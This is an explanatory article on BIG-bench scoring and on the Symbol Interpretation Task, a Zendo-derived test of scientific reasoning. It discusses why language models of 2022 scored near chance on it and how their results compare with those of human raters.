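# Scientific reasoning in large language models, and how to read BIG-bench results on reasoning tasks

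## What is BIG-bench, and what would count as scientific reasoning?

BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, is a collection of 204 tasks for testing language models. About 450 authors from 132 institutions created it and published it in 2022, along with scores for the leading models of the time and, on many tasks, for people. Its subjects include linguistics, childhood development, mathematics, physics, social bias and software. One task, the Symbol Interpretation Task, is a small model of scientific inquiry. Norelli (2023), the task's lead author, reports in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* that every model tested on it scored at about the level of guessing. How to interpret that result depends on how BIG-bench scores answers and on what "scientific reasoning" should mean.

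### From an answer to a score

A language model is a program that produces text. Current models learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of writing, much of it from the internet. "Large" means that the network has billions of adjustable values, called parameters. Since almost any question can be written as text to continue, one model can translate, do arithmetic and take exams. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, defines a benchmark as a curated selection of questions and answers that gives an objective measure of a model's performance. Kearns also notes that AI researchers mostly report a good score on a mathematics benchmark as though it were mathematical ability. This habit causes much of the difficulty in interpreting BIG-bench results.

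A prompt is the text that a tester gives to a model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes few-shot prompting, the usual method on BIG-bench, in which the tester puts a few solved examples before the question and the model completes the text without further training. The examples are there largely to show the model which task to do. Without them, a model trained only to predict the next word could sensibly continue "Paris:" with a country, a weather report or the price of a hotel room.

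On a multiple-choice question the model need not write anything at all. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, set out the procedure. The tester takes each answer option in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens (words or pieces of words), each one conditional on the question and on the tokens before it:

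score of an option = log P(token 1 | question) + log P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Every extra token lowers the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so some testers divide by the option's length to correct for this. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's answer is right, so it doesn't improve when the right option moves from last place to a close second.

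Under exact-match scoring, the model writes its own answer and gets credit only if the text is identical to the reference answer. A nearly right answer gets no credit, but random guessing also scores almost nothing, whereas it can score quite well on multiple choice. The chance level, which is the expected score from random guessing, is 50% with two options, 25% with four and 20% with five. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports results for DeepMind's Gopher models on 62 of BIG-bench's multiple-choice tasks. The questions had between two and 34 options, so the chance level ranged from 50% to about 3%. A raw accuracy of 40% would be below chance on questions with two options but impressive on questions with 34.

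Averaging such scores makes things worse. *PoETa v2* (2025), a paper on a Portuguese benchmark, gives the arithmetic: a random model that takes one four-option task and one open-ended task averages 12.5%, a number with no useful meaning. BIG-bench's answer is to rescale each task before averaging. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives the formula, here multiplied by 100:

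normalised score = 100 × (raw − low) / (high − low)

"Low" and "high" are fixed for each task. Low is typically the chance level and high a perfect score, so 0 means poor performance and 100 very good performance. On BIG-bench's Hindu mythology quiz, chance was 25% and the best model scored around 76%, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*. If high is 100%, the model's normalised score is (76 − 25) / 75, or 68 on the scale of 100.

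### What went into BIG-bench, and what came out

The organisers accepted tasks on ten criteria. For instance, a task had to make sense to people, not already be solved by models of the time, and be "not solvable by memorizing the internet". The accepted tasks include finding the winning move in a chess position, guessing a film from a row of emojis, and playing a part in a mock trial. The criteria favoured tasks that models were failing at, so low scores in 2022 partly reflect how the tasks were chosen.

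Most BIG-bench tasks are fixed files of questions and answers. The rest are programs, which can hold an exchange with the model and react to what it writes. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) counted 212 tasks, of which 170 were fixed files, leaving only about 40 in which a model's choice could affect what it saw next. Totals vary a little with the date and method of counting; Wei and colleagues sorted 210, and the published figure is 204.

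Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, gathered more than 56,000 experiment records from BIG-bench, covering prompts with between zero and five solved examples. The models came from these families:

| Model family | Company | Release | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 125 million to 175 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | November 2021 | 44 million to 280 billion |
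| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 8, 62 and 540 billion |
| BIG-G | Google | June 2022 | 2 million to 137 billion |
| BIG-G sparse | Google | June 2022 | 51 million to 46 billion |

"Sparse" models use only part of the network for each piece of text. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The BIG-bench results come from plain next-word predictors, most of which lacked the later training that makes a model follow instructions or reason at length before it answers.

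Larger models did better on BIG-bench, but their scores stayed low. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports that BIG-G's average accuracy on multiple-choice tasks with three solved examples rose from nearly 33% with a few million parameters to around 42% with more than a hundred billion, a gain of nine points for a model tens of thousands of times larger. Averaged over all tasks, the best models scored under 20 on the normalised scale. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) compare this with the score of nearly 100 that one would expect of human experts. A normalised score of 20 corresponds to a raw accuracy of 40% on a four-option task and 36% on a five-option task, not 20%.

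How scores change with model size also varies widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. According to Norelli, tasks that rely on knowledge or memory improved gradually with size, while tasks with several steps or brittle scoring tended to jump at some particular size. Wei and colleagues sorted each task by the shape of its curve. Scores rose smoothly on many tasks, but on many others they stayed near chance until some threshold and then climbed, which Wei and colleagues call an "emergent" ability. On about 45 tasks, including the Symbol Interpretation Task, the curve was flat, with no model better than random.

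### BIG-bench Lite and BIG-Bench Hard

Running a new model on more than 200 tasks takes a lot of compute, so most later work uses a subset. BIG-bench Lite is a smaller set of 24 tasks that the organisers selected to reduce this burden. Ye and colleagues count 42 because they count subtasks separately. The tasks include debugging, emoji films, Hindu mythology, logic grid puzzles, misconceptions in Russian, and the Symbol Interpretation Task. Ye and colleagues could not find any disclosure of how the organisers chose them. Having a human baseline cannot have been the sole criterion, since at least 67 tasks in the full collection have one.

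BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH, has explicit rules, which Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, list. Its makers started from the whole collection and threw out:

- tasks with more than three subtasks;
- tasks with fewer than 103 examples (presumably so that 100 remain after three serve as worked examples in the prompt);
- tasks without scores from human raters;
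- tasks scored by anything other than multiple choice or exact match;
- tasks on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater.

Twenty-three tasks remained. Four of the five rules are practical filters, and the last selects tasks that a particular generation of models failed. None requires a task to test reasoning, let alone scientific reasoning. A typical BBH item, from a task on Boolean expressions, is to evaluate "not ( ( not not True ) )", which is False. The first rule excludes the Symbol Interpretation Task because it has five subtasks, so the BBH scores reported in many papers don't cover it.

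BBH is also not a good sample of BIG-bench. Ye and colleagues tried to predict a model family's scores on the remaining tasks from its scores on a subset. Eight well-chosen tasks predicted them as accurately as the 24 tasks they counted in BBH, and so did 16 tasks picked at random. In one case, the prediction from BBH ranked two models in the wrong order. As they point out, nobody designed BBH for this purpose. Still, a BBH average is evidence about 23 hard tasks and should not be treated as a score for BIG-bench as a whole.

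### Facts, set problems and inquiry

When people discuss benchmarks, they use "science" to cover at least three abilities. Two of them are knowing scientific facts, such as which element has atomic number 26, and solving set problems, such as working out the speed of a ball at the bottom of a ramp with a given angle.

The third ability, inquiry, is scientific reasoning proper. It consists of forming hypotheses, choosing tests that could refute them, and revising beliefs by the results. For example, a gardener whose seedlings keep dying on one shelf might suspect a draught from the window, but see that overwatering would explain the deaths equally well. The gardener then moves half the plants to a sheltered shelf, waters all of them as before, and gives up the draught theory when the moved plants die too. Inquiry draws on facts and problem-solving, since someone who knows nothing about roots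 will not think of overwatering, but a person can have plenty of both without ever testing a hypothesis.

The last part of the definition, revising by the results, rules out changing an answer without new evidence. Pawitan and Holmes gave three models from 2024 questions from two BBH tasks, then told them to think again carefully, with no new evidence. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 switched so many right answers to wrong ones that their accuracy fell. Norelli worries about the opposite weakness, that language models take in every training example uncritically. The examples that clash most with what a model has learned change its parameters most, whereas a scientist would check a surprising observation before accepting it. The objection has some force, but it is about training and doesn't address how a trained model handles evidence in its prompt.

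Norelli would also require an artificial scientist to pose its own questions and explain its findings to people. Norelli's example is OLIVAW, a program that learned to play Othello at a world-class level from scratch, but whose knowledge was all stored in network weights that no human player could learn from. These requirements are reasonable for a scientist but arguably too strict for a test of reasoning, since a gardener who finds the cause and tells no one has still reasoned well.

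A fixed multiple-choice task can easily test factual knowledge and the ability to solve set problems, but it can test only part of scientific inquiry. The task's author can provide some observations and several hypotheses and ask the model to pick the hypothesis that fits, which is roughly the format of the Symbol Interpretation Task. The author could even list four experiments and ask which would best distinguish between two theories. But the author has already come up with the hypotheses and the experiments, and the model's choice doesn't affect what it sees next. Coming up with a hypothesis, testing it and responding to the result requires some interaction, which BIG-bench supported only in its programmatic tasks.

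The curves that Wei and colleagues sorted are weak evidence that the three abilities improve differently as models grow. Scores on a task about the periodic table rose smoothly with model size, while on one set of physics questions models stayed near chance until PaLM. Scores stayed flat on the Symbol Interpretation Task and on twenty questions, a game that depends on choosing what to ask. Tasks that BIG-bench's contributors had labelled "repeated interaction" were also flat unusually often. The evidence is weak because scores were flat on Sudoku, simple text editing and a task on grammatical tense too, and none of these tests inquiry.

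What the low scores of 2022 showed about the models tested then is a separate question from what models can do now. The old scores are no guide to current models, since Pawitan and Holmes cite figures showing that GPT-4 had already matched or beaten the human score on 17 of the 23 BBH tasks by 2024. Higher scores on the same fixed questions can't fully show what models can do now either, because a model can answer all of them without ever choosing a test to run.

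## What did the BIG-bench task modelled on science test, and who could solve it?

The Symbol Interpretation Task (SIT) is derived from Zendo, a board game by Kory Heath. One player invents a secret rule about arrangements of coloured plastic pieces, such as "contains at least one green piece", and builds one arrangement that follows the rule and one that breaks it. The other players take turns building arrangements, and the rule-maker marks each one as following or breaking the rule. A player can also guess the rule. If the guess is wrong, the rule-maker can prove it by building an arrangement that fits only the guess or only the rule. The first player to state the rule correctly wins.

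Good Zendo players work like the gardener with the dying seedlings. A player who suspects that the rule is about green pieces builds an arrangement without any, to see whether it breaks the rule, instead of building another one full of green pieces. Zendo therefore involves every part of inquiry on a small scale. SIT involves much less of it, because the game was simplified twice before it became a BIG-bench task.

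### Odeen, a smaller Zendo

*Explanatory Learning* (Norelli, Mariani and colleagues, 2022) made the first simplification, a game called Odeen. An Odeen structure is a row of six places. Each place is empty or holds a square, a pyramid pointing up or a pyramid pointing down, in red or blue. That gives seven options per place and 7⁶ = 117,649 possible structures. The secret rules, such as "at least one square at the right of a red pyramid", come from a small language of shapes, colours, quantities and positions. Two statements can be joined with "and" or "or", and the language allows 24,794 rules in total.

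An Odeen player sees 32 structures, each tagged to show whether it follows the rule, and doesn't build any. The designers guarantee that no rule with a different meaning fits all 32 tags, so in effect they have already run the experiments. Norelli explains that they picked the first ten structures by looking for nearly identical pairs with opposite tags, which is how people often play Zendo, and the other 22 to remove any remaining ambiguity. Norelli and colleagues list the fact that the player doesn't gather the observations as a limitation, and suggest a version in which the player does.

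Odeen players don't have to state the rule either, because the same rule can be worded in many ways. A player who thinks of "exactly one upward pyramid" as "no fewer than one upward pyramid and no more than one" has worded the rule clumsily but should still win. Players instead show that they know the rule by correctly tagging 1,176 new structures, about 1% of the total.

Two different rules can agree on 99% of structures, so a player can tag accurately without having the right rule. The researchers therefore used a stricter measure, the nearest rule score. It compares the player's 1,176 tags with those each rule in the language would produce, and counts the game as won only if the true rule is the closest match.

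### Learning the language of explanations

People can play Odeen from the first game because they already know what "square" and "at least" mean. Norelli and colleagues wanted a machine to learn such meanings too. The rules are strings of symbols that initially mean nothing to the machine, and it has to work out the language from a collection of past games, each with its rule and tagged structures. They call this problem Explanatory Learning.

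The formal version is short. Let U be the set of all structures. A phenomenon P is the part of U that follows some rule. A language is a set of strings together with an interpreter I, a function that takes a structure x and a string e and returns 1 or 0. The string e is an explanation of P if, for every x in U,

I(x, e) = 1 when x is in P, and I(x, e) = 0 when it is not.

The learner never sees I and has to approximate it from past games. In the communication problem, the learner receives the explanation of a new phenomenon and has to predict which structures belong to it, like a student using a textbook in a language they are still learning. In the scientist problem, the learner receives only some tagged structures and has to find the explanation as well as make the predictions.

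Their solution to the scientist problem, the Critical Rationalist Network, consists of two transformers, the type of neural network that underlies large language models. One, the conjecture generator, reads the tagged structures and writes a candidate rule. The other, a learned interpreter, reads a rule and a structure and predicts the tag. In a new game, the generator writes 300 candidate rules. The interpreter applies each of them to the 32 structures, and the system uses the rule that gets the most tags right to tag the new structures. The name refers to Karl Popper's critical rationalism, the view that knowledge grows through conjectures that observations can refute. The system keeps or rejects each candidate rule as a whole, whereas ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters slightly with each example.

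For comparison, the researchers trained two end-to-end transformers, which predict a new structure's tag directly from the tagged structures. One was trained without the rules. The other also learned to write out a rule, but its tags didn't depend on the rule it wrote. All three systems had similar numbers of parameters and were trained on the same 1,438 games, with 1,000 tagged structures per game. The researchers then tested them on 1,132 games whose rules were not equivalent to any in the training set.

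| System | Nearest rule score | New structures tagged correctly | Written rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Rationalist Network | 77.7% | 98.0% | 73.7% |
| End-to-end, also writes a rule | 22.5% | 90.5% | 3.5% |
| End-to-end, tags only | 15.6% | 89.8% | none written |

The end-to-end networks tagged about 90% of structures correctly, but by the stricter measure they had the right rule in fewer than a quarter of the games. The Critical Rationalist Network also did much better on rules that needed a new combination of familiar words. The researchers had left "exactly two" out of the training rules but included "exactly one" and "at least two". Of the 72 test rules containing "exactly two", the Critical Rationalist Network found 40%, and the end-to-end networks found 4% and 0%.

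Since all three systems are transformers, the result is mostly evidence for proposing many rules, checking each against the data and keeping the best. The end-to-end network that wrote rules produced one rule per game, without checking it. The procedure also needed many training games. With 500 instead of 1,438, the nearest rule score fell from 77.7% to 31.9%.

A stricter version of the network accepted a candidate only if that candidate fitted all 32 structures, and otherwise returned "unknown". It found the right explanation in 861 games and returned "unknown" in the other 271. The standard version was right in 880 games and wrong in the other 252. The stricter version therefore gave 19 fewer right answers but no wrong ones, which is a much better result for a scientist.

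### One SIT question, worked in full

The second simplification turned Odeen into SIT, a multiple-choice questionnaire for language models. Most of the same researchers worked on both. A language model has already learned English from its training data, so SIT doesn't supply any past games. Instead, the prompt gives a key to the symbols, followed by two rows of six symbols and five sentences. The solver must pick the sentence that fits both rows. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists 990 such questions.

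The basic version has nine symbols. They are circles and squares in red, blue and yellow (🔴 🔵 🟡 🟥 🟦 🟨), a red triangle pointing up (🔺), a red triangle pointing down (🔻) and an empty space (_). Here is an invented question in the same format:

Row 1: 🔺 🟦 _ 🟡 🟨 🔴

Row 2: 🟨 🔵 _ 🔻 🟦 🟨

| Sentence | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A. There are exactly two yellow squares. | No, there is one | Yes |
| B. There is at least one triangle pointing up. | Yes | No, it points down |
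| C. There is at least one circle touching a triangle. | No | No |
| D. There is at least one blue square to the right of a triangle. | Yes | Yes |
| E. There is exactly one circle and at least one yellow square. | No, there are two circles | Yes |

The answer is D. In row 1, the triangle is in the first place and the blue square is in the second. In row 2, they are in the fourth and fifth. C fails because the triangle in row 1 has only a blue square beside it, while the triangle in row 2 is between an empty space and a blue square. E fails on row 1 because it joins two claims with "and", and only one of them is true there.

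None of this is difficult, but it takes several abilities at once, which Norelli lists. The solver has to treat 🟨 as an object and "yellow square" as words about it, and use the key to connect them. It must also recognise shapes, colours and directions, count, compare positions, and handle "and" and "or". A weakness in any of these can produce a wrong answer, and readers can't tell which from the score. The emojis themselves were probably not the obstacle, since the largest PaLM model scored 91% on guessing films from emojis, though recognising a shark is easier than counting squares.

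Someone who can do only part of the task should still do better than chance. In the invented question, checking only row 1 would leave B and D, raising the chance of guessing correctly from one in five to one in two. Under multiple-choice scoring, however, the models of 2022 wrote nothing before they answered, so they could not work through the ten checks in the table one at a time.

In the terms of Explanatory Learning, SIT tests the interpreter, which judges whether a sentence fits a structure. A small transformer can learn to do that almost perfectly. When Norelli and colleagues gave their trained interpreter the correct rule for an Odeen game, its tagging accuracy rounded to 100%. It had learned from more than a million tagged examples in a simpler world with two colours and no circles, so the comparison with SIT is loose. Still, the result suggests that SIT was hard for a language model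 because the model had to do the checks from a description in the prompt, without training for this particular world.

### The five subtasks

SIT has five versions, which differ only in the key. In the table the examples of keys are illustrative.

| Subtask | How the key might describe a red square | What it was meant to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 🟥 is a red square | Reading and checking, with ordinary meanings |
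| Agnostic emoji-side | 🐙 is a red square | Attaching familiar words to unrelated symbols |
| Agnostic name-side | 🟥 is a X Y | Using placeholders instead of meaningful words |
| Tricky | 🟥 is a der erauqs | Combining the task with another skill, reading words backwards |
| Adversarial | 🔵 is a red square | Overriding a meaning learned in training |

The task was meant to measure what Norelli calls malleability in the use of symbols. Norelli takes the idea from Santoro and colleagues, who argue that fluent symbol users know that meanings are conventions people can change by agreement. Scientists often change meanings this way. For example, physicists defined "work" so that someone who holds a heavy box still for an hour does no work on it.

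The versions were meant to be compared with one another, and Norelli expected plain to be the easiest. Emoji-side should be the easiest of the four altered versions, because the model only has to accept a new definition for a symbol that has no competing definition. Name-side resembles how programmers use variable names, so a model that did well on it would have an ability it also needs for reading code. Tricky is name-side with a clue, since a model that can reverse a string can recover the ordinary words. Doing better on tricky than on name-side would suggest that a model could apply its other skills while still learning the key. Adversarial should be the hardest, because the model has to set aside an existing association as well as learn a new one.

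This is a good design. If a model scored 80% on the plain version and 30% on the adversarial one, we could say with some confidence that it could count and compare positions but could not set aside the usual meaning of 🔵. But the design depends on models being able to do the plain version.

### Who could solve it

They could not. Norelli reports these scores for Google's PaLM models, which saw five solved examples before each question:

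| Solver | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 19.0% |
| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 19.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 21.9% |
| Average human rater | 36.8% |
| Best human rater | 100% |
| Chance level | 20% |

A model with 67 times as many parameters scored about three percentage points higher, and its score was close to chance. The GPT-3 and BIG-G models did no better.

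Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, tested a bilingual English and Chinese model from the same period, developed by Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI. They ran it on SIT with zero, one and three solved examples and compared its results with published ones for GPT-3 and the largest PaLM. Every score was between −0.63 and 2.77 on the normalised scale, where 0 is chance, which corresponds to between 19.5% and 22.2% of answers correct. GPT-3 had both the lowest score, with one solved example, and the highest, with three, so it is hard to see any pattern in the differences between models.

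No model clearly beat chance on any of SIT's five subtasks, so there was no gap between subtasks to interpret, and the results showed nothing about malleability. Norelli had expected this after seeing the plain results, and hoped that stronger models would make the comparison possible.

Other research soon provided some evidence that models can become more flexible with symbols. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, gave models extra training on examples in which arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar" replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative". The models got better at using arbitrary symbols, and also at following swapped labels in the prompt, which is roughly what the adversarial subtask requires. These were classification tasks without rows of shapes, so the results don't show how the models would have done on SIT.

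The best human rater solved SIT fully, but the average rater got nearly two answers in three wrong, so Norelli's description of the task as "fully solved by humans" is true only of the best performance. The average rater scored about 15 points higher than the largest PaLM, and the best rater scored 78 points higher. How seriously to take the model's failure depends a great deal on which rater is the right comparison. SIT also has the widest gap between people and machines among the 24 tasks of BIG-bench Lite. Norelli describes the gap as the widest in BIG-bench, but the table covers only those 24 tasks, so it can't show whether this holds for all the BIG-bench tasks with human scores.

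Norelli's thesis, from October 2023, also calls the tested models the state of the art. It discusses GPT-4, which had come out that March, but the SIT scores are for the older models in BIG-bench.

Nobody appears to have published SIT scores for any model released between 2024 and 2026. Old BIG-bench tasks usually get new scores through BIG-Bench Hard, which leaves SIT out. Current models would probably score above chance, given how quickly they overtook the human raters on most of BIG-Bench Hard and how easily the worked example above breaks down into small steps. Norelli's comparison between the five subtasks requires a model that can pass the first one, and none has yet been shown to.

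### Does failing SIT mean that a model can't be a scientist?

Norelli argues that language models lacked three traits a scientist needs: a check against reality, scepticism about data and awareness of their own ignorance. Norelli presents the SIT result as the culmination of this argument, but SIT is much more relevant to some of these traits than to others.

The check against reality gets the most support. Norelli argues that people writing about the world often think of a continuation that would read well, then drop it because it isn't true, and that language models keep such sentences because they lack that signal. Norelli's example of the consequences is Galactica, a language model for scientists that Meta withdrew after three days. SIT requires a solver to reject well-formed sentences that don't match the facts. For example, "There are exactly two yellow squares" is good English but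 doesn't match row 1. The models of 2022 didn't reject such sentences reliably, at least when they had to answer at once. But they could equally have misread the key or miscounted the squares, and neither mistake would show that they lacked the check.

Norelli doesn't think this deficit is permanent. The thesis cites work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a GPT-style model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from records of games. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the model's predictions changed to match. Norelli concludes that language models can build and use models of a world, and that they rely on surface patterns because they have been trained only on text.

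SIT provides no evidence about scepticism. The key and the rows are always accurate, so the solver never has a reason to doubt them. The adversarial subtask even penalises scepticism, since a solver who rejected the statement that 🔵 is a red square because it contradicts past evidence would get the question wrong. Norelli's complaint is in any case about training, and SIT doesn't train the model.

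SIT also doesn't test awareness of ignorance. None of the five options is "I don't know", and a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one, so it makes sense for both people and models to guess. The strict version of the Critical Rationalist Network, by contrast, could answer "unknown", and did so in 271 games. Norelli suggests that a language model might recognise its ignorance by producing several answers and comparing them, and reports a hypothesis that this would take more than one call to a model. That hypothesis looks dated, because current models can write out and compare several answers in a single call before committing to one.

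Norelli also argues in the thesis that more training data may not be enough, borrowing a thought experiment from the journalist Timothy B. Lee about a physics student whose test scores rise with every textbook page she reads. On that trend she should overtake Einstein, but in her doctorate she reaches questions that no textbook answers, and the curve flattens. The flat SIT scores from 8 to 540 billion parameters are a poor example of this, because parameters aren't data. Also, the student gets stuck because nobody knows the answers yet, whereas anyone can answer a SIT question by patiently checking five sentences against two rows.

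The largest difference between SIT and science is in what the solver has to do.

| | Zendo | Odeen | SIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the rule | The player | The player | The designers, who offer five |
| Who chooses the observations | The players, by building | The designers | The designers |
| Evidence | Grows with each turn | 32 tagged structures | 2 rows |
| How to win | State the rule | Tag new structures | Pick the sentence that fits |

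Even a correct SIT answer involves little discovery. According to Norelli, every Odeen structure satisfies between 10,000 and 14,000 of the 24,794 possible rules, so two structures would typically leave thousands of rules that fit both, and a Zendo player with only two matching arrangements would still be far from identifying the right one. SIT's language is similar, and its correct answers can be identified only because the other four sentences on the list are false.

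SIT therefore tests whether a solver can interpret a hypothesis and check it against data. Every scientist needs that ability, so the failures of 2022 showed a real weakness in those models. Passing would have shown little about forming hypotheses and nothing about choosing experiments. Norelli concludes that an artificial scientist still needs, among other things, curiosity and agency, including the ability to do experiments. SIT involved neither. Later work has restored the experiments. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) turns Zendo into words so that language models can play it, and *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) tests AI agents on an interactive version with pictures.

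## What does a score near chance show beside a human score?

The largest PaLM model scored 21.9% on SIT, against 20% for guessing, 36.8% for the average rater and 100% for the best rater. We need to know how many questions there were to judge whether the model did better than guessing. To compare it with people, we need to know who the raters were, how many took part and under what conditions they worked.

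### How far 21.9% is from guessing

A guesser rarely scores exactly 20%. On 100 questions with five options, one guesser might get 17 right and the next 24. The standard error gives the typical size of this luck. For a solver who has probability p of getting each of n questions right, it is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.2 this comes to 0.4/√n, so luck shrinks slowly as questions are added:

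| Questions | Standard error of a guesser's score | PaLM's lead of 1.9 points, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 0.5 |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.5 |

By convention, researchers start to take a difference seriously at about two standard errors. SIT has 990 questions in TensorFlow's catalogue, so the last row applies if PaLM answered all of them. It probably did, because its scores on some small tasks match a whole number of right answers out of the full question count. For example, it scored 38.2% on a 34-question debugging task, which is 13 right answers, and 90.0% on a 60-question task about lines of code, which is 54.

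A model guessing at random would match or beat PaLM 540B's score of 21.9% about 7% of the time. That would be weak evidence of ability if PaLM 540B had been the only model tested, but many were. With ten guessers, there is an even chance that at least one would score this high. The two smaller PaLM models scored slightly below 20%, and guessers score below 20% about half the time.

This doesn't prove that PaLM was guessing, because its score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 19% to 24.5%. A model that knew the answer to one question in 20 and guessed the rest would average 24%, which is within that range. We can say that PaLM solved few or no SIT questions.

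The subtasks are harder to compare with one another. If the 990 questions are split evenly, each subtask has 198, and the difference between two scores obtained by guessing has a standard error of four points. Norelli planned to compare the five versions, but a gap between two of them would have had to be about eight points to be convincing. Using the same rows in every version would help, because the scores could then be compared question by question.

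Readers usually have to do this arithmetic themselves. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 16% used any statistical test. It recommends reporting the number of questions and giving an uncertainty estimate for every main score.

The other adjustment corrects for chance. BIG-bench's normalised score does this when "low" is the chance level and "high" is 100%. After this correction, PaLM 540B gets 1.9/80, or 2%, and the average rater gets 16.8/80, or 21%. If a solver either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the corrected score is the share of answers the solver knows.

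Very different groups of raters could average 36.8% on SIT. Every rater might know a fifth of the answers and guess the rest. A fifth of the raters might solve everything while the others click at random. Or everyone might rule out two or three wrong sentences each time and guess from those left. The second explanation would make SIT easy for anyone who made the effort, while the other two would make it hard for nearly everybody. The average doesn't show which explanation is right, although the best rater's 100% shows that at least one person did more than eliminate a few options.

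### What can hold a model at chance

Even a little skill should raise a SIT score. Suppose a model can check one row on one question in ten, and that this leaves two possible sentences, as in the worked example. The model would score 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20% = 23%, which is 2.4 standard errors above chance on 990 questions. So either PaLM could do very little of the reasoning, or something kept its reasoning from affecting the answer.

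Models may score near chance because they have trouble reading the symbols. People see a red square, but a language model receives numerical codes for pieces of text. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, explain that PaLM splits any character missing from its vocabulary into bytes. In the standard encoding, 🟥 and 🟦 are four bytes each and differ only in the last one. Unicode added them in 2019, nine years after the red and blue circles, so PaLM had probably seen them less often. PaLM's success at guessing films from emojis is only weak evidence against this explanation, since those emojis are mostly common. Better evidence against it is that models also scored at chance on the agnostic emoji-side subtask, which uses other emojis.

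The answer format could also explain a score near chance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a testing framework from Google, warns that quirks in a task's structure can raise or lower scores for both people and AI systems, and recommends testing each ability in several formats. SIT uses only one format, and a model that could judge a single sentence as true or false might still do badly when it has to choose among five.

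A model might also prefer some options regardless of the question. One that always chose the first option would score 20% if the designers had spread the right answers evenly across positions. Under BIG-bench's scoring, a preference for certain sentences seems more likely, because the model chooses the option to which it assigns the highest probability as text. Such a preference can hide knowledge. If the two rows double the probability of the right sentence, but a wrong one started out ten times as probable as the right one, the model still chooses the wrong one.

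Each explanation predicts something different, so fairly simple tests could separate them:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't read the symbols | Write "red square" in place of 🟥 | The score rises |
| The format is unfamiliar | Ask about one sentence at a time, true or false | Accuracy is clearly above 50% |
| The model prefers certain sentences | Hide the two rows | It mostly picks the same sentences as before |
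| The model prefers certain positions | Reorder the options | It keeps choosing the same position |
| The model can't combine the steps | Start with one row and simple sentences, then add the second row and "and" or "or" | Accuracy starts high and falls with each addition |

Only the last of these is a failure of reasoning in the usual sense. The SIT scores alone are not good evidence of such a failure, but a chance score becomes good evidence once the other tests have found no other explanation.

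People can also fail a task for reasons other than poor reasoning. A corrected score of 21% is more likely to mean that many raters were bored, hurried or confused by the instructions than that the average rater can barely reason about rows of coloured shapes, and a model's score deserves the same scrutiny.

### PaLM and people on 24 tasks

Norelli gives scores for PaLM, the average rater and the best rater on the 24 tasks of BIG-bench Lite. These are some of them, in per cent:

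| Task | PaLM 540B | Average rater | Best rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for social bias | 96.3 | 59.9 | 88.4 |
| Translating invented languages | 66.3 | 21.6 | 54.8 |
| Reading comprehension in Persian | 49.2 | 1.5 | 30.0 |
| Linguistics puzzles | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hindu mythology | 95.4 | 61.9 | 100 |
| Describing a line of code | 90.0 | 60.6 | 100 |
| Same speaker or different, in a play | 53.1 | 52.2 | 100 |
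| Judging whether an argument is valid | 53.3 | 54.1 | 80.0 |
| Logic grid puzzles | 42.4 | 45.1 | 100 |
| Symbol Interpretation Task | 21.9 | 36.8 | 100 |

PaLM 540B beat the average rater on 17 of the 24 tasks, but it beat the best rater on only the first four in the table. Someone could therefore use the same results to argue that language models had or had not overtaken people in 2022, depending on whether they compared PaLM with the average rater or the best one.

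Published summaries differ in which human score they compare models with. Narang and Chowdhery report that PaLM 540B did better than the average person across 58 BIG-bench tasks. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports that no model beat the best human on any task. That claim conflicts with Norelli's table, probably because the article's figures leave out PaLM 540B, the largest PaLM. The article's best model score on Hindu mythology is around 76%, but PaLM 540B got 95.4%.

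The 17 wins are weaker evidence than they seem. One is on the linguistics puzzles, where PaLM scored 0.1% and everyone in the human team scored zero. Another is on the play task, which has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. PaLM scored 53.1% and the humans 52.2%. After correction for chance, those scores are 6% and 4%, which looks more like both failing the task than PaLM winning it. Six of the 24 comparisons were decided by less than three points. PaLM would have had 15 wins if it had lost all six, and 21 if it had won them all.

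The size of PaLM's lead also depends on what the raters knew. Summed across all 24 tasks, PaLM's net lead is 278 points. More than half, 155 points, comes from five tasks that reward specialised knowledge: reading Persian, identifying languages, Hindu mythology and two tasks on computer code. PaLM was trained on an enormous amount of text in many languages, including a lot of code. A rater who has never studied Persian or programming lacks knowledge, which has little to do with how well they reason.

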